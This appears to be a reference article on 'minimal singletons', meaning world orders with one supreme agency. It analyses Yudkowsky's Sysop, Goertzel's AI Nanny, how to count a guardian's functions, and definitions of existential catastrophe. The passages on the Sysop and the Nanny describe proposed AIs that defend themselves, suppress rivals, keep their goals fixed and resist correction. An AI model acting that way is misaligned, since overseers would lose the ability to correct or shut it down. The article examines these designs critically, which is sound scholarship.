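# The Core Functions of a Minimal Singleton, and How to Tell Them Apart

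## What is a minimal singleton, and what jobs have been proposed for it?

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, in *What is a Singleton?* (2006). A world government with real authority over every state would be a singleton, and so would a machine so capable that nobody could overrule it. A minimal singleton would perform only a few functions and leave everything else to the people, states and firms living under it. Its appeal is that it might protect everyone against a few disasters that separate governments handle badly, without creating a world state that runs everybody's life.

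Proposals for a minimal singleton usually give it some mixture of four jobs. Threat-blocking means preventing existential catastrophes, which are human extinction or other permanent, drastic losses of humanity's potential (writers draw the boundary in different places). Rival prevention means stopping any other agency from becoming able to match or overrule the singleton. Self-defence means protecting the singleton's own existence and working order. Coordination means solving global coordination failures, in which separate agents, each acting on its own incentives, reach a result that all of them like less than another they could have reached together. The usual example is an arms race, in which both sides pay for weapons that leave neither safer.

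These may not be four different jobs, since an agency that stops a hostile state from building a doomsday weapon seems to do at least three of them in one act.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's definition names two powers of a singleton. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could exert effective control over major features of its domain, "including taxation and territorial allocation". He introduces these with the words "among its powers", so there may be others. Whether something counts as a singleton also depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth would not count if independent space colonies or alien civilisations could reach it, while several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

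Later in the same paper, he says that all singletons share "one essential property", the ability to solve global coordination problems. His four examples of such problems include arms races and undesirable paths of evolution.

Three of the four jobs are already in the definition. The first power covers two of them, since preventing threats to the singleton's existence is self-defence and preventing threats to its supremacy is rival prevention. The essential property is the third job, coordination. Threat-blocking isn't listed separately, but it is included indirectly through coordination, because the first coordination problem on the list is an arms race that could end in extinction.

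Bostrom neither derives the essential property from the two powers nor treats it as independent of them. The powers can solve some coordination problems: an agency that nobody can challenge, and that controls taxes and territory, can tax a polluter, divide up a disputed asteroid or punish whoever breaks a disarmament deal. But they don't guarantee the essential property, because control over major features may not include control over the feature that causes the problem. A world government could collect taxes, draw borders and put down every rebellion, and still have no way of finding out who overuses antibiotics. It would hold both powers and fail to solve a global coordination problem. One could reply that such a government doesn't yet control enough to be a singleton, but this reply uses the essential property to define "major features", which makes the derivation circular.

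A second gap in the definition is that it covers only what a singleton can do, so a singleton's job has to be specified separately. A world dictator who could end a ruinous contest between two provinces but prefers to watch it still heads a singleton.

Many different things could be a singleton. Bostrom names a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability), and a human mind copied into a computer, enhanced and brought to world domination. He also allows cases with no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold fundamentally the same values, those cultures and their values would together form an agency in his broad sense. A moral code that everyone followed would also be a singleton if it were prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society. Such a code could spread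 by requiring its followers to favour one another. Once enough people had joined and could check on one another, it would be in the holdouts' own interest to join. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the concept loosely, requiring that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

These leaderless cases fit the essential property better than they fit the two powers. A moral code can coordinate people, but it is hard to say in what sense it levies taxes.

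A singleton need not do much to meet the definition. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that those living under it would hardly notice from day to day, acting as "a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions". Those conditions might guarantee security, or the machine might perform "some other minimal governmental tasks", which he does not list. He warns against assuming that a singleton must share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micro-managing and expanding their own powers, though he thinks some would.

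His account of the dangers also gives a reason to want a minimal singleton. When one state among many stagnates, others overtake it, its people emigrate, foreign ideas and techniques filter in, and neighbours may intervene. None of this can happen under a bad singleton, because nothing lies outside it. He suggests that a good singleton might reduce the danger by deliberately maintaining a variety of societies within itself. A singleton with few jobs would leave room for that variety, as long as its jobs stayed few.

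### Functions, mandates and powers

Much of the confusion about how many jobs a singleton has comes from failing to distinguish functions, mandates, and lower-level powers. A function is a job the singleton exists to do, identified by its aim. A mandate states the singleton's functions and sets out what it may and must do. A lower-level power is a capacity for carrying out a function, such as surveillance, interdiction, rule-making, or raising resources.

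In a police force, for example, preventing violence is a function, the statute that sets up the force is its mandate, and the right to search a house is a lower-level power. The same search could serve a different function, such as collecting unpaid tax, and violence could fall without any searches. Bostrom's paper treats both taxation, a lower-level power, and solving coordination problems, a function, as abilities of a singleton. Mixing the levels does no harm for his purposes.

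Two early designs for a limited guardian, both from people who wanted to build advanced AI, show why the levels need separating. Each gives the guardian more jobs than its description suggests.

### The Sysop

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used "Sysop", computing slang for the system operator who runs a shared machine, to mean a superintelligence that would act as the operating system of the inhabited world. In September 2000 a critic asked him how such a machine could calculate the best of all possible worlds. In *Re: Fwd: Earthweb from transadmin*, Yudkowsky (2000) replied that he was not proposing this, and that he would instruct the Sysop to be friendly while preserving individual rights. The critic had also asked who would guard the system against self-replicating machines, whether they arose within it or invaded from outside. Yudkowsky answered that "Solar Defense is the Sysop's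 problem". He treated defending the Solar System as an obvious part of the Sysop's job, though his stated instruction did not mention it.

*Creating Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky 2001) gives the full argument, starting from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most of humanity lives as software in self-governing communities called polises. Yudkowsky imagines every new superintelligence founding its own polis, so that people can pick the one whose rules they like. Most of the founders will be good, but sooner or later one will be an aggressor that swallows everyone who isn't behind an impregnable defence. If every polis does have an impregnable defence, a ruling class in one of them can create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody can break in to stop it. He calls this the "hell polis" problem. Because one of these problems arises whether attack or defence has the advantage, he concludes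 that a Friendly AI (his term for one that reliably acts for the good of people) would probably install a single underlying system for the Solar System and later for all of human space.

Stopping the aggressor counts as both threat-blocking and rival prevention. The hell polis is harder to place because its rulers don't threaten the Sysop or anyone else outside, and they like the result they have, so it isn't a coordination failure. The more natural reading is that the Sysop has a fifth job, protecting individuals from abuse, though one could stretch "existential catastrophe" to cover torture on that scale. Yudkowsky had said as much about this fifth job in 2000, when he made individual rights part of the Sysop's instructions.

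In Yudkowsky's footnotes, a person who disliked interference could do as he pleased with any matter he controlled, but the system would refuse to let him turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house. This is protection against ordinary crime, a much smaller harm than human extinction. Yudkowsky also considers how to stop people copying themselves into poverty. He suggests dividing the available mass among the six billion people then alive, tracking property rights from then on, and requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to give that citizen a minimum living allowance. This is a clear example of the coordination function, and it uses the control over territory that Bostrom put in his definition. The Sysop interferes little ("omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness", in the words of the laser footnote), but a system that allocates the matter of the Solar System and vetoes every assault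 has a broad mandate, even if people rarely notice it.

The Sysop is therefore limited by its purpose. Yudkowsky insists that it is a means, not a moral basic, and that the AI would adopt it only because of its predicted results. If it were true, for example, that no single entity can be trusted with power, a Friendly AI would not set up a Sysop. In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Yudkowsky (2001) rejected a correspondent's idea of programming the Sysop to shut down once everyone under it had reached a certain level of development. Under pressure severe enough to break the arrangement, the Sysop "stops being a Sysop" and becomes a Friendly superintelligence that has rejected the scheme. People could then leave if they wished.

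This limit is real but odd, because the machine itself judges whether the job is still worth doing, and the superintelligence remains after the Sysop has gone, presumably with the same capacities. The arrangement therefore depends entirely on the machine being Friendly. Yudkowsky thought he knew how to approach that problem, while others doubted anyone could solve it.

In August 2001, a contributor to the mailing-list thread *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots* raised a different objection, that a ruling AI must grow more complex whenever another system in society does, in order to keep ahead of it. Either the AI limits everyone's growth, or society ends up inside an ever larger system that spends most of its resources watching itself. If that is right, a protector can't both stay a fixed size and leave people free to develop.

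### The AI Nanny

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, chose the first branch and openly proposed restricting growth. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) argues that nobody can halt technology, that small groups can do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and that governments are too slow to keep watch. He also thinks a guardian of modest intelligence would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman one with guaranteed good intentions. He proposes a machine about as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would hold things steady while people work out how to bring about a good Singularity, the upheaval he expects from machines far more intelligent than we are, and would then go away, as a nanny does.

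He presents the design as a list of capacities followed by seven built-in goals, and calls it simplified and idealised. The table lists all the capacities and goals.

| Item in Goertzel's design | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Intelligence somewhat above human level, with explicit goals that determine its actions | Lower-level power, useful for any function |
| Connection to worldwide surveillance, online and physical | Lower-level power, useful for any function |
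| Control of robots, robot factories, building automation, self-driving cars | Lower-level power, useful for any function |
| Strong inhibition against modifying its built-in goals | Self-defence, if "working order" includes its goals |
| Strong inhibition against rapidly modifying its own intelligence | No function: a limit on the Nanny |
| Mandate to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | No function: a time limit, and the reverse of rival prevention |
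| Mandate to help abolish disease, involuntary death, and scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers | None of the four |
| Mandate to prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals | Self-defence and rival prevention; threat-blocking only by implication |
| Strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance | No function: a limit on the Nanny |
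| Mandate to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest it has misread its goals | No function: a means of correction |

The most surprising omission from the list is the prevention of existential catastrophes, since the whole case for the Nanny is that technology may destroy us. The list covers some of these catastrophes indirectly. A plague that killed everyone would defeat the goal of abolishing involuntary death, so the clause on threatening technologies would forbid it. But that clause might allow a technology that permanently stunted human prospects while keeping people healthy, fed and alive. The list also omits coordination, although much of the argument depends on it. Goertzel dismisses voluntary restraint on the ground that if the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would see an opportunity and press on.

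Goertzel gives the Nanny a stronger role in preventing rivals in his replies to critics than in his list. Steve Omohundro, another AI researcher, had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel answers that this applies to systems competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. It would be smarter and more powerful than any human, and its goals would include "the maintenance of this situation for 200 years", a mandate to stay supreme that is not among the seven items on his list.

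The mandate to abolish disease, death and scarcity is the one that most clearly doesn't fit a design whose stated purpose is to buy time. It is a welfare programme larger than any government has tried.

Goertzel says the Nanny could be launched again for another couple of centuries if the hard problems were still unsolved after 200 years. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?*, also considers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity forever. The Nanny is dependable because it keeps its goals, but this also makes it hard to correct. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the question of what happens if someone spots a fatal flaw soon after the launch.

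LessWrong's wiki entry *Nanny AI* rewords Goertzel's clause on technology as a goal to prevent any technological development that would hinder the Nanny, which is purely self-defence. The small change in wording matters because Goertzel's own version protects the machine's ability to pursue its *other* goals, so how much it forbids depends on what those goals are.

According to the LessWrong entry, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems that a Friendly AI poses. If they are right, Goertzel's premise that the Nanny is the easier project is wrong. Giving a machine fewer jobs does not by itself ensure that it understands them as its makers did.

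### Why the number matters

Suppose the founders of a singleton set up an agency whose mandate has one function, threat-blocking. The agency cannot prevent catastrophes if it has been destroyed, so it will protect itself. It also cannot prevent them if another power can veto its inspections, so it will want to keep other powers weak. If self-defence and rival prevention are only means of threat-blocking, the founders' limits on threat-blocking apply to them too, and the agency may weaken another power only where that helps to prevent a catastrophe. But if they are functions in their own right, they can continue after the original danger has passed, and the limits on threat-blocking do not cover them.

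The problem is most serious for a singleton that begins with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, because nobody could correct its mandate afterwards. Goertzel's clause on technology shows how a mandate can gain this extra reach without anyone requesting it. If the Nanny's other goals concerned only survival, the clause would cover weapons, plagues and hostile machines. With ending scarcity among the goals, it also covers any invention that would interfere with supplying housing or computers. The wording of the clause would be the same in both cases, so anyone who objected to the wider coverage would have to object to the welfare goal.

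## How can one tell two functions from one function described twice?

One act can seem to carry out several functions at once, as when a singleton destroys the laboratory where a hostile state is building a doomsday weapon. Philosophers have similarly argued since the 1950s about how many things a person does when one arm movement has several results.

### One act or several?

The best-known example is in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a short philosophy book on what it is to act on purpose. A man moves his arm up and down to operate a pump, which refills a house's water supply with water that poisons the people living there. Anscombe says he performs one action, which has four descriptions. Moving his arm is operating the pump because his fingers are round the handle. It is also refilling the supply because of where the pipes lead, and poisoning the household because of what is in the water.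 If the water were clean, the last description would be false, but his arm would move in the same way.

Each of Anscombe's four descriptions after the first gives the purpose of the one before it. The man moves his arm to operate the pump, operates the pump to refill the supply, and refills the supply to poison the household. She therefore thought it equally correct to say that he has four intentions or just one, the last of these. Some true descriptions of what he does don't belong in this series. If he knows about the poison but says that he doesn't care and is only doing his job, poisoning people is not his reason for pumping, although he still poisons them. Anscombe also questioned whether a man's intentions are simply whatever he says they are.

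The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the same answer for a person who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. He also proposed that two descriptions pick out the same event if and only if the events they describe have exactly the same causes and effects, a rule that Pfeifer (1989) writes out in symbols in *Actions and Other Events*.

Alvin Goldman and others used this rule against Davidson, who held that a gunman's pulling the trigger and his killing the victim are one act. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but it sounds false to say that the killing caused the gun to fire, so by Davidson's rule there must be two acts. The legal philosopher Michael Moore replied that such sentences are true but sound odd because the end repeats information already given at the beginning.

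Goldman (1994), in *Action and Crime*, answers with a case that Moore's explanation doesn't fit. Ned plays the piano, which puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. If Ned does only one thing, then his putting Dolly to sleep caused Molly to wake up. That seems plainly false, and repetition can't explain why, because there is none in this case. Goldman's arguments all rely on the principle that if two things are really one, they have all their properties in common, so a single difference is enough to separate them. For example, a spy might openly say that he has come to collect the garbage and thereby secretly signal who he is. Because only the signalling is secret, Goldman counts two acts.

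Goldman connects the acts through the word "by". Ned wakes Molly by playing the piano, and he plays the piano by moving his fingers. Goldman draws these connections as a tree with the bodily movement at its root. Anscombe's example would give a tree with a single line, because the man does each thing by doing the one before it. Ned's tree forks because his playing both wakes Molly and puts Dolly to sleep, and he does neither by doing the other.

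The dispute remains unsettled. Pfeifer defends the one-act view against Goldman's objections, while Beardsley (1975), in *Actions and Events*, takes a position in between. He counts two acts when one produces the other by causing something, as when Ned's playing causes Molly to wake, but only one when the descriptions differ just in detail, as with saying "hello" and saying it loudly. He also saw that the count can have practical consequences. In a passage that Pfeifer quotes, Beardsley describes a newspaper report of a woman who shot her boyfriend outside a New Jersey bar. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. Beardsley asks how there can be two crimes of possession, each with its own punishment, if she possessed the weapon only once.

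One can count functions without settling this dispute. As Goldman notes, his opponents accept that killing and curling a finger are different *types* of act, even though they think a particular killing can be the same event as a particular curling. Functions are types of job rather than single events. The strike on the laboratory may therefore be one act that carries out two or three functions, so counting the singleton's acts won't show how many functions it has. The shape of Goldman's tree is more useful. If the singleton blocks the threat by weakening its rival, weakening the rival may be only a means. If destroying the laboratory does both, and neither result comes about through the other, the tree forks, and one must ask whether the singleton aimed at both.

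### Purpose and contribution

Philosophers of biology have had a parallel argument about what counts as a function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound, but we ordinarily say that only the pumping is its function. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they thump. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the whole debate and regards much of the later work as a refinement of it.

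Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, objects that Wright never explains his use of "because", which needs explaining as much as "function" does. Cummins allows that a maker's reasons can explain why an object is there, as when someone puts a pointer on a sundial so that its shadow will show the time. But nobody put hearts into animals, and Cummins denies that what a heart does explains why animals have one.

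He starts instead from a larger system and something it can do, and he defines a part's function relative to an explanation of how the system does it. Part x has the function of doing F in system s if x can do F in s and the explanation adequately accounts for what s can do partly by citing that ability. The heart's function is to pump, relative to an explanation of how the circulatory system carries food and oxygen around the body. On an assembly line that makes several products, a worker's skill may be irrelevant to making one product and still be his function in making another.

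Counting functions by purpose and counting them by contribution can give different totals. Suppose a merchant hires a night watchman only to keep thieves out of a warehouse. On his rounds the watchman has twice smelled smoke and put out a small fire, and the town's fire brigade now relies on him. He has one function by purpose but two by contribution, because an explanation of how the town controls its fires has to mention him. Conversely, if the merchant hires a man to guard against both thieves and fire but gives him no means of fighting a fire or raising the alarm, the man has two functions by purpose but only one by contribution, since a function in Cummins's sense requires the ability to perform it.

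A singleton set up by founders, like the sundial, was made for reasons, so purpose is the natural way to identify the functions in its mandate. Some singletons would have no founders. Bostrom's self-spreading moral code, for example, exists because its followers favour one another, while its contribution to the world may be an end to wars. Functions defined by contribution also require a larger system to contribute to. Cummins points out that we speak of an organism's function only when we treat it as part of something bigger, such as a hive or an ecosystem. A singleton in Bostrom's sense is the whole world order, so strictly only the agency at its top can have functions of this kind.

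The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls argument over the one correct analysis of function "quite pointless" and finds uses for more than one. That seems right here too. An analysis by purpose settles what the founders authorised, while one by contribution can reveal jobs the agency has taken on since, as the watchman took on fires.

### Four tests

The four tests below are working tools made for this reference, not an established method. They use Goldman's form of argument, which is to look for something true of one function and false of the other.

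- Independence: can a situation call for one function and not the other, and can the reverse happen too?
- Means: could an agent have the powers for one function and lack those for the other?
- Completion: do the two functions finish, or fall idle, under different conditions?
- Conflict: can the two functions require opposite acts in the same case?

Suppose the merchant has hired his watchman to guard a cloth warehouse against both thieves and fire. The watchman walks one route every hour, with one lamp, one bunch of keys and one whistle, so he might seem to have a single job, walking the rounds.

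The independence test easily separates guarding against thieves from guarding against fire. A burglar with a crowbar and no matches requires only the first, while a spark from a faulty stove requires only the second. The functions must differ in both directions, because a difference in one direction shows only that one function is wider than the other. For example, an arsonist requires fire prevention, but a faulty stove doesn't require arson prevention, so preventing arson is part of preventing fire.

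Under the means test, two functions are different if someone can have the powers for one and lack those for the other. A watchman who knows where the water main is and can carry buckets, but is too frail to face an intruder, has the powers to deal with fire but not with burglary, so these are different functions. If he had all the powers for both and used the same ones for both, the test would prove nothing. His whistle might summon a constable who was also the town's fireman, and a burglary would still be a different thing from a fire. As in Ned's forked tree, the watchman looks for both thieves and fire by walking his rounds, but he doesn't look for fire by looking for thieves. In the same way, one surveillance network could serve every function of a singleton without making them a single function.

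The functions are also distinct because one can be completed while the other remains. If the merchant sells the cloth and leaves the building empty, thieves have nothing to take, but the building can still burn. If he fits perfect sprinklers, the watchman can forget about fire but must still watch for thieves. Keeping the lamp lit, by contrast, is only a means. The watchman tends the lamp because he needs to see, so he has no reason to tend it once his rounds end. If he came back every night to trim the wick after the merchant had demolished the warehouse, tending the lamp would have become an aim in its own right, as a singleton's self-defence might.

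Conflict is evidence of two functions only when neither function's aim can settle it. If the building is on fire and a gang is waiting outside, the watchman should unlock the doors to let the fire brigade in, but he should also keep them locked to keep the gang out. The aim of preventing fire can't settle this conflict, because it gives no weight to theft. A single function can also give reasons for opposite acts, since opening the doors in a fire lets in both the hoses and the air that feeds the flames. But the watchman can settle that conflict by the aim of preventing fire alone, by asking which choice will save more of the building.

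Functions that always occur together can pass the conflict test too. Suppose that every gang in town cuts through the shutters with a blowtorch and sets the cloth alight, and that nothing else ever starts a fire. The town's records would contain no case that called for one function alone. The aims would still differ, because one concerns who has the cloth and the other concerns whether it burns. A watchman who arrives as the gang is driving off with half the stock, while the other half smoulders, has to decide whether to chase the cart or fetch water.

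The independence test should therefore cover possible cases as well as past ones, since one gang with a set of lockpicks would be enough to separate the two functions. Which possibilities to include is a matter of judgement. For a warehouse, it is enough to consider what might plausibly happen in that town during the watchman's working life. A singleton might last for centuries, so its founders would have to consider a far wider range.

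The merchant might object that the watchman has only one job, preventing losses. He has a point, because asking Anscombe's question "Why?" about looking for thieves and about looking for fire leads to the same answer, saving the stock. But a vague enough final aim would merge any list of functions this way, and all four of a singleton's proposed jobs could become "the good of humanity". The tests can also split functions too finely. A burglar at the north door calls for a guard there and not at the south door, but nobody would say that a watchman with two doors has two functions.

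How finely to divide functions depends on why one is counting them. *Counting Actions* (1980), a dissertation, argues similarly that circumstances, not the concept of an action, determine whether someone has performed one act or two. Constitutional lawyers also have to choose how finely to divide the functions of government. The purpose of counting functions in a mandate is to decide which limits apply to which powers, so it makes sense to separate them only where the founders would want different limits. The merchant might let his watchman break into a tenant's locked room if he smells smoke, but not if he suspects the tenant of theft. He would have no reason to write separate rules for the north and south doors.

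Merging the functions would also change who makes the hard decisions. If the watchman has two functions, the merchant has to tell him which comes first when there is a fire inside and a gang outside. If his only function is to prevent losses, he can estimate the loss from each choice and decide for himself whether to open the doors. A merchant who dislikes the result can rewrite the instructions or dismiss the watchman the next morning, but the founders of a singleton might not be able to do either.

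## How broad is a mandate to block existential threats?

Founders who give a singleton the only function of blocking existential threats have to decide what counts as an existential catastrophe. If only extinction counts, the singleton might have nothing to do for centuries. If falling far short of the best possible future also counts, it could have reasons to intervene in a peaceful and prosperous world.

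### From extinction to lost potential

The simplest definition restricts existential catastrophe to extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, phrase it as an event that ends the existence of our descendants, before proposing a broader definition of their own. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, refines the extinction definition. Humanity can't outlive the universe, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. Evolving into a new species, being replaced by other intelligent, sentient beings, or leaving Earth for good need not be one. Her best version of the extinction definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. A singleton with the cruder mandate of preserving *Homo sapiens* might have to stop people from altering their own genes.

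Cotton-Barratt and Ord use an example to test the definition of existential catastrophe as human extinction. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, prevents rebellion through mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under this definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. They think the worst of the damage came earlier, because once the regime was secure, something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. A singleton charged only with preventing extinction would have to deal with the volcano, but it would have to oppose the regime only so far as the regime left people less able to survive.

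Bostrom included such cases from the start. In his 2002 definition, which Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, quotes, an existential risk is one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he specified that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for desirable development. He also sorted existential catastrophes into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, which means having close to the greatest economic productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve:

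- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity, for example because civilisation collapses and never recovers.
- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal way that nobody can put right.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

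The class of permanent stagnation greatly enlarges a singleton's job, since a world that stayed safe and stopped developing would be a catastrophe.

Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) shortens the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Greaves considers this essentially equivalent to Bostrom's version, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord also uses "humanity" broadly, and in a passage quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity* he says he does not mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment. His definition covers extinction, as well as collapses and dystopias from which humanity can never recover. Another post, *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, gives as examples of dystopia a world locked into a single fundamentalist religion and one that has replaced people with unfeeling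 machines without realising how much less valuable the machines were. The post adds that some dystopias could begin with little or no bloodshed.

The breadth of the mandate depends heavily on what "potential" means. If it is the value of the best future still possible, almost nothing can destroy it. Greaves imagines a world dictatorship with a 1 per cent chance of falling to its opponents. The best future is still possible, so by this measure no potential has been lost. Strictly, even extinction leaves that future possible, because a quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom. Alternatively, potential might be how well things would probably go if humanity followed the best possible course. But a dictatorship is frightening because nobody expects humanity to follow that course once it is in place. Ord mentions both readings in a note, and Greaves rejects both.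 Either would suit a bad singleton, since a world dictator who could reform but never does would have destroyed no potential.

### Loss of expected value

Greaves concludes that the only satisfactory reading of "potential" is expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed this, using a similar case of a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. They thought it was unclear whether the regime's takeover was an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. It seems wrong to say it wasn't, but odd to say it was if people later escape, since the loss then wasn't permanent.

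They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 1 per cent. The takeover cuts expected value from 100 to 1. If the regime later makes escape impossible, expected value falls from 1 to 0, which is a second existential catastrophe because all the remaining expected value is lost.

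Greaves makes the definition more exact by using extinction as the yardstick. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(now) − E(C) > α × [E(now) − E(X)]

Here E(now) is the expected value of the future as things stand, E(C) is what it would be if C happened, E(X) is what it would be if humanity immediately but painlessly died out, and α is a large fraction. She suggests 90 per cent for α but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable. If E(now) is 100 and E(X) is 0, an event that lowers expected value to 30 is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent but not if it is 90 per cent. Greaves thinks this vagueness is appropriate, because the ordinary concept is vague too. In a mandate, though, whether the singleton may intervene would depend on the value of α.

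The mandate's breadth also depends on which probabilities are used. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have objective probabilities in mind, while Greaves prefers those supported by the available evidence, which differs from person to person. She leaves open whose evidence should count, mentioning the speaker's and that of humanity as a whole. If a singleton used its own evidence, it would decide how far its own mandate reached, and those living under it might not know enough to challenge its decision.

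In another refinement, Greaves counts only the losses an event would cause, not those it would reveal. For example, if advanced AI had made a world dictatorship permanent and only the inner circle knew, a public discovery would lower everyone's estimate of the future without doing any damage. She doubts that counting the discovery as a catastrophe would lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it, because avoiding bad news also means giving up the chance of good news. That is true of someone who weighs expected value carefully, but a guardian with a list of events to prevent might censor anyone investigating the dictatorship.

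Finally, Greaves requires the loss to be permanent. She imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of tormented people this century. They die without descendants, and life returns to normal. The loss could be as large as that from extinction, but it would be short-lived, and she excludes such cases as unrealistic. The exclusion matters more for a singleton like Yudkowsky's Sysop, because it would leave any short-lived hell polis outside the threat-blocking mandate.

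### A lower bar

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sets a lower bar. It considers whether some future technology would devastate any civilisation that lacked much stronger policing or global governance. It defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom wanted to know what would justify drastic measures such as mass surveillance or a world government. He argues that even people who dislike such measures might reasonably accept them to avoid a nuclear holocaust, so the threshold doesn't need to be as high as extinction.

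This bar is lower because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover, but narrower because it excludes losses that involve no destruction. A singleton that used it would have more to do than one that guarded only against extinction, but would still have no duty to rescue people from a peaceful, orderly dystopia.

### Five cases

The table applies the definitions to five cases, assuming the singleton knows how each would turn out if it did nothing. In the first, an engineered pandemic kills a fifth of humanity and the survivors rebuild. In the second, a permanent world dictatorship keeps most people in misery. In the third, a permanent ban on new technology leaves living standards where they are today. In the fourth, conscious life disappears over several generations as capable machines with no experiences replace people.

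*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, is the source of the comfortable future, which it calls "Common-sense utopia": a world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in freedom and peace. Here, that world uses only a small fraction of the resources within humanity's reach.

| Must the singleton act? | Extinction only | Bostrom's lost potential (2013) | Ord's lost potential (2020) | Lost expected value | Vulnerable world bar |
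|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic kills a fifth of humanity | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Permanent world dictatorship | No | Yes, as flawed realisation | Yes, as unrecoverable dystopia | Yes | No, if the takeover is bloodless |
| Permanent ban on new technology | Only if it leaves people unable to survive a later disaster | Yes, as permanent stagnation | Yes | Yes, if progress would probably have brought much more value | No |
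| Slow disappearance of conscious life | Yes, if the definition requires sentience | Yes, as flawed realisation | Yes | Yes, if the whole process counts as one event | No |
| Comfortable future far short of what was possible | No | Yes, if the shortfall is permanent and drastic | Only if people can no longer reach anything better | Only if people had reason to expect much better | No |

Some of the verdicts in the table are less certain than they look. Nobody would know before an outbreak whether a pathogen would kill a fifth of humanity or all of it, so an extinction-only singleton would have to act against many plagues that wouldn't have caused extinction. The dictatorship might also meet the vulnerable world threshold, since it could easily be "at least as bad" as the death of 15 per cent of the population. But Bostrom applies that comparison to destructive events, and a bloodless takeover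 doesn't seem to be one.

Whether the singleton must stop unfeeling machines from replacing conscious life depends on how its mandate defines existential catastrophe. Greaves's version of the extinction definition requires sentience, so under it the singleton must act. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's simple version leaves it unclear whether the machines would be our "descendants". The expected value definition can miss a gradual replacement because it concerns events. If each year's replacements reduced expected value by 1 per cent, no single year would contain a catastrophe, but after a century the total loss would be about 63 per cent. Greaves discusses a version that compares expected value at two times, which catches gradual losses if the times are far enough apart.

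The three broad definitions give different answers about the comfortable future because each measures loss from a different starting point. Bostrom's classes compare the result with what humanity could have achieved. Ord's definition refers to destroyed potential, and people who could still do better have not destroyed theirs, though they may be wasting it. The expected-value definition compares the result with what was likely beforehand, so a world that was already heading for mediocrity loses nothing by becoming mediocre.

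### From preventing to steering

Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition counts a failure to achieve something wonderful as a catastrophe. They propose a separate term, existential eucatastrophe, for an event that greatly increases expected value, such as the origin of life. Greaves shows that a single act often serves both aims, so the work can't be neatly divided between a guardian who prevents catastrophes and other people who pursue eucatastrophes.

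Suppose that humanity will either settle into excellent institutions, giving a future worth 100, or fail to, giving a future worth 10. Extinction is worth 0. If the chances are even, expected value is 55. Success would raise it by 45 and failure would lower it by 45, a change of 82 per cent either way. Improving the chance of good institutions therefore helps both to prevent a catastrophe and to promote a eucatastrophe. If success is already 99 per cent likely, expected value is 99.1. Success would then add less than 1 per cent, while failure would remove 90 per cent, so protecting the status quo is again purely preventive.

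On a broad definition, a threat-blocker is purely preventive only when a good future is already likely. Otherwise it has to steer towards one. By the independence test, blocking extinction and steering towards a good future are different functions. A singleton may need to stop a plague even if the world it saves will be mediocre, and the excellent institutions in the example may need its help when nothing threatens anybody's survival. The founders would probably also want different limits on each function, since stopping a plague requires much less agreement about how people should live than steering does.

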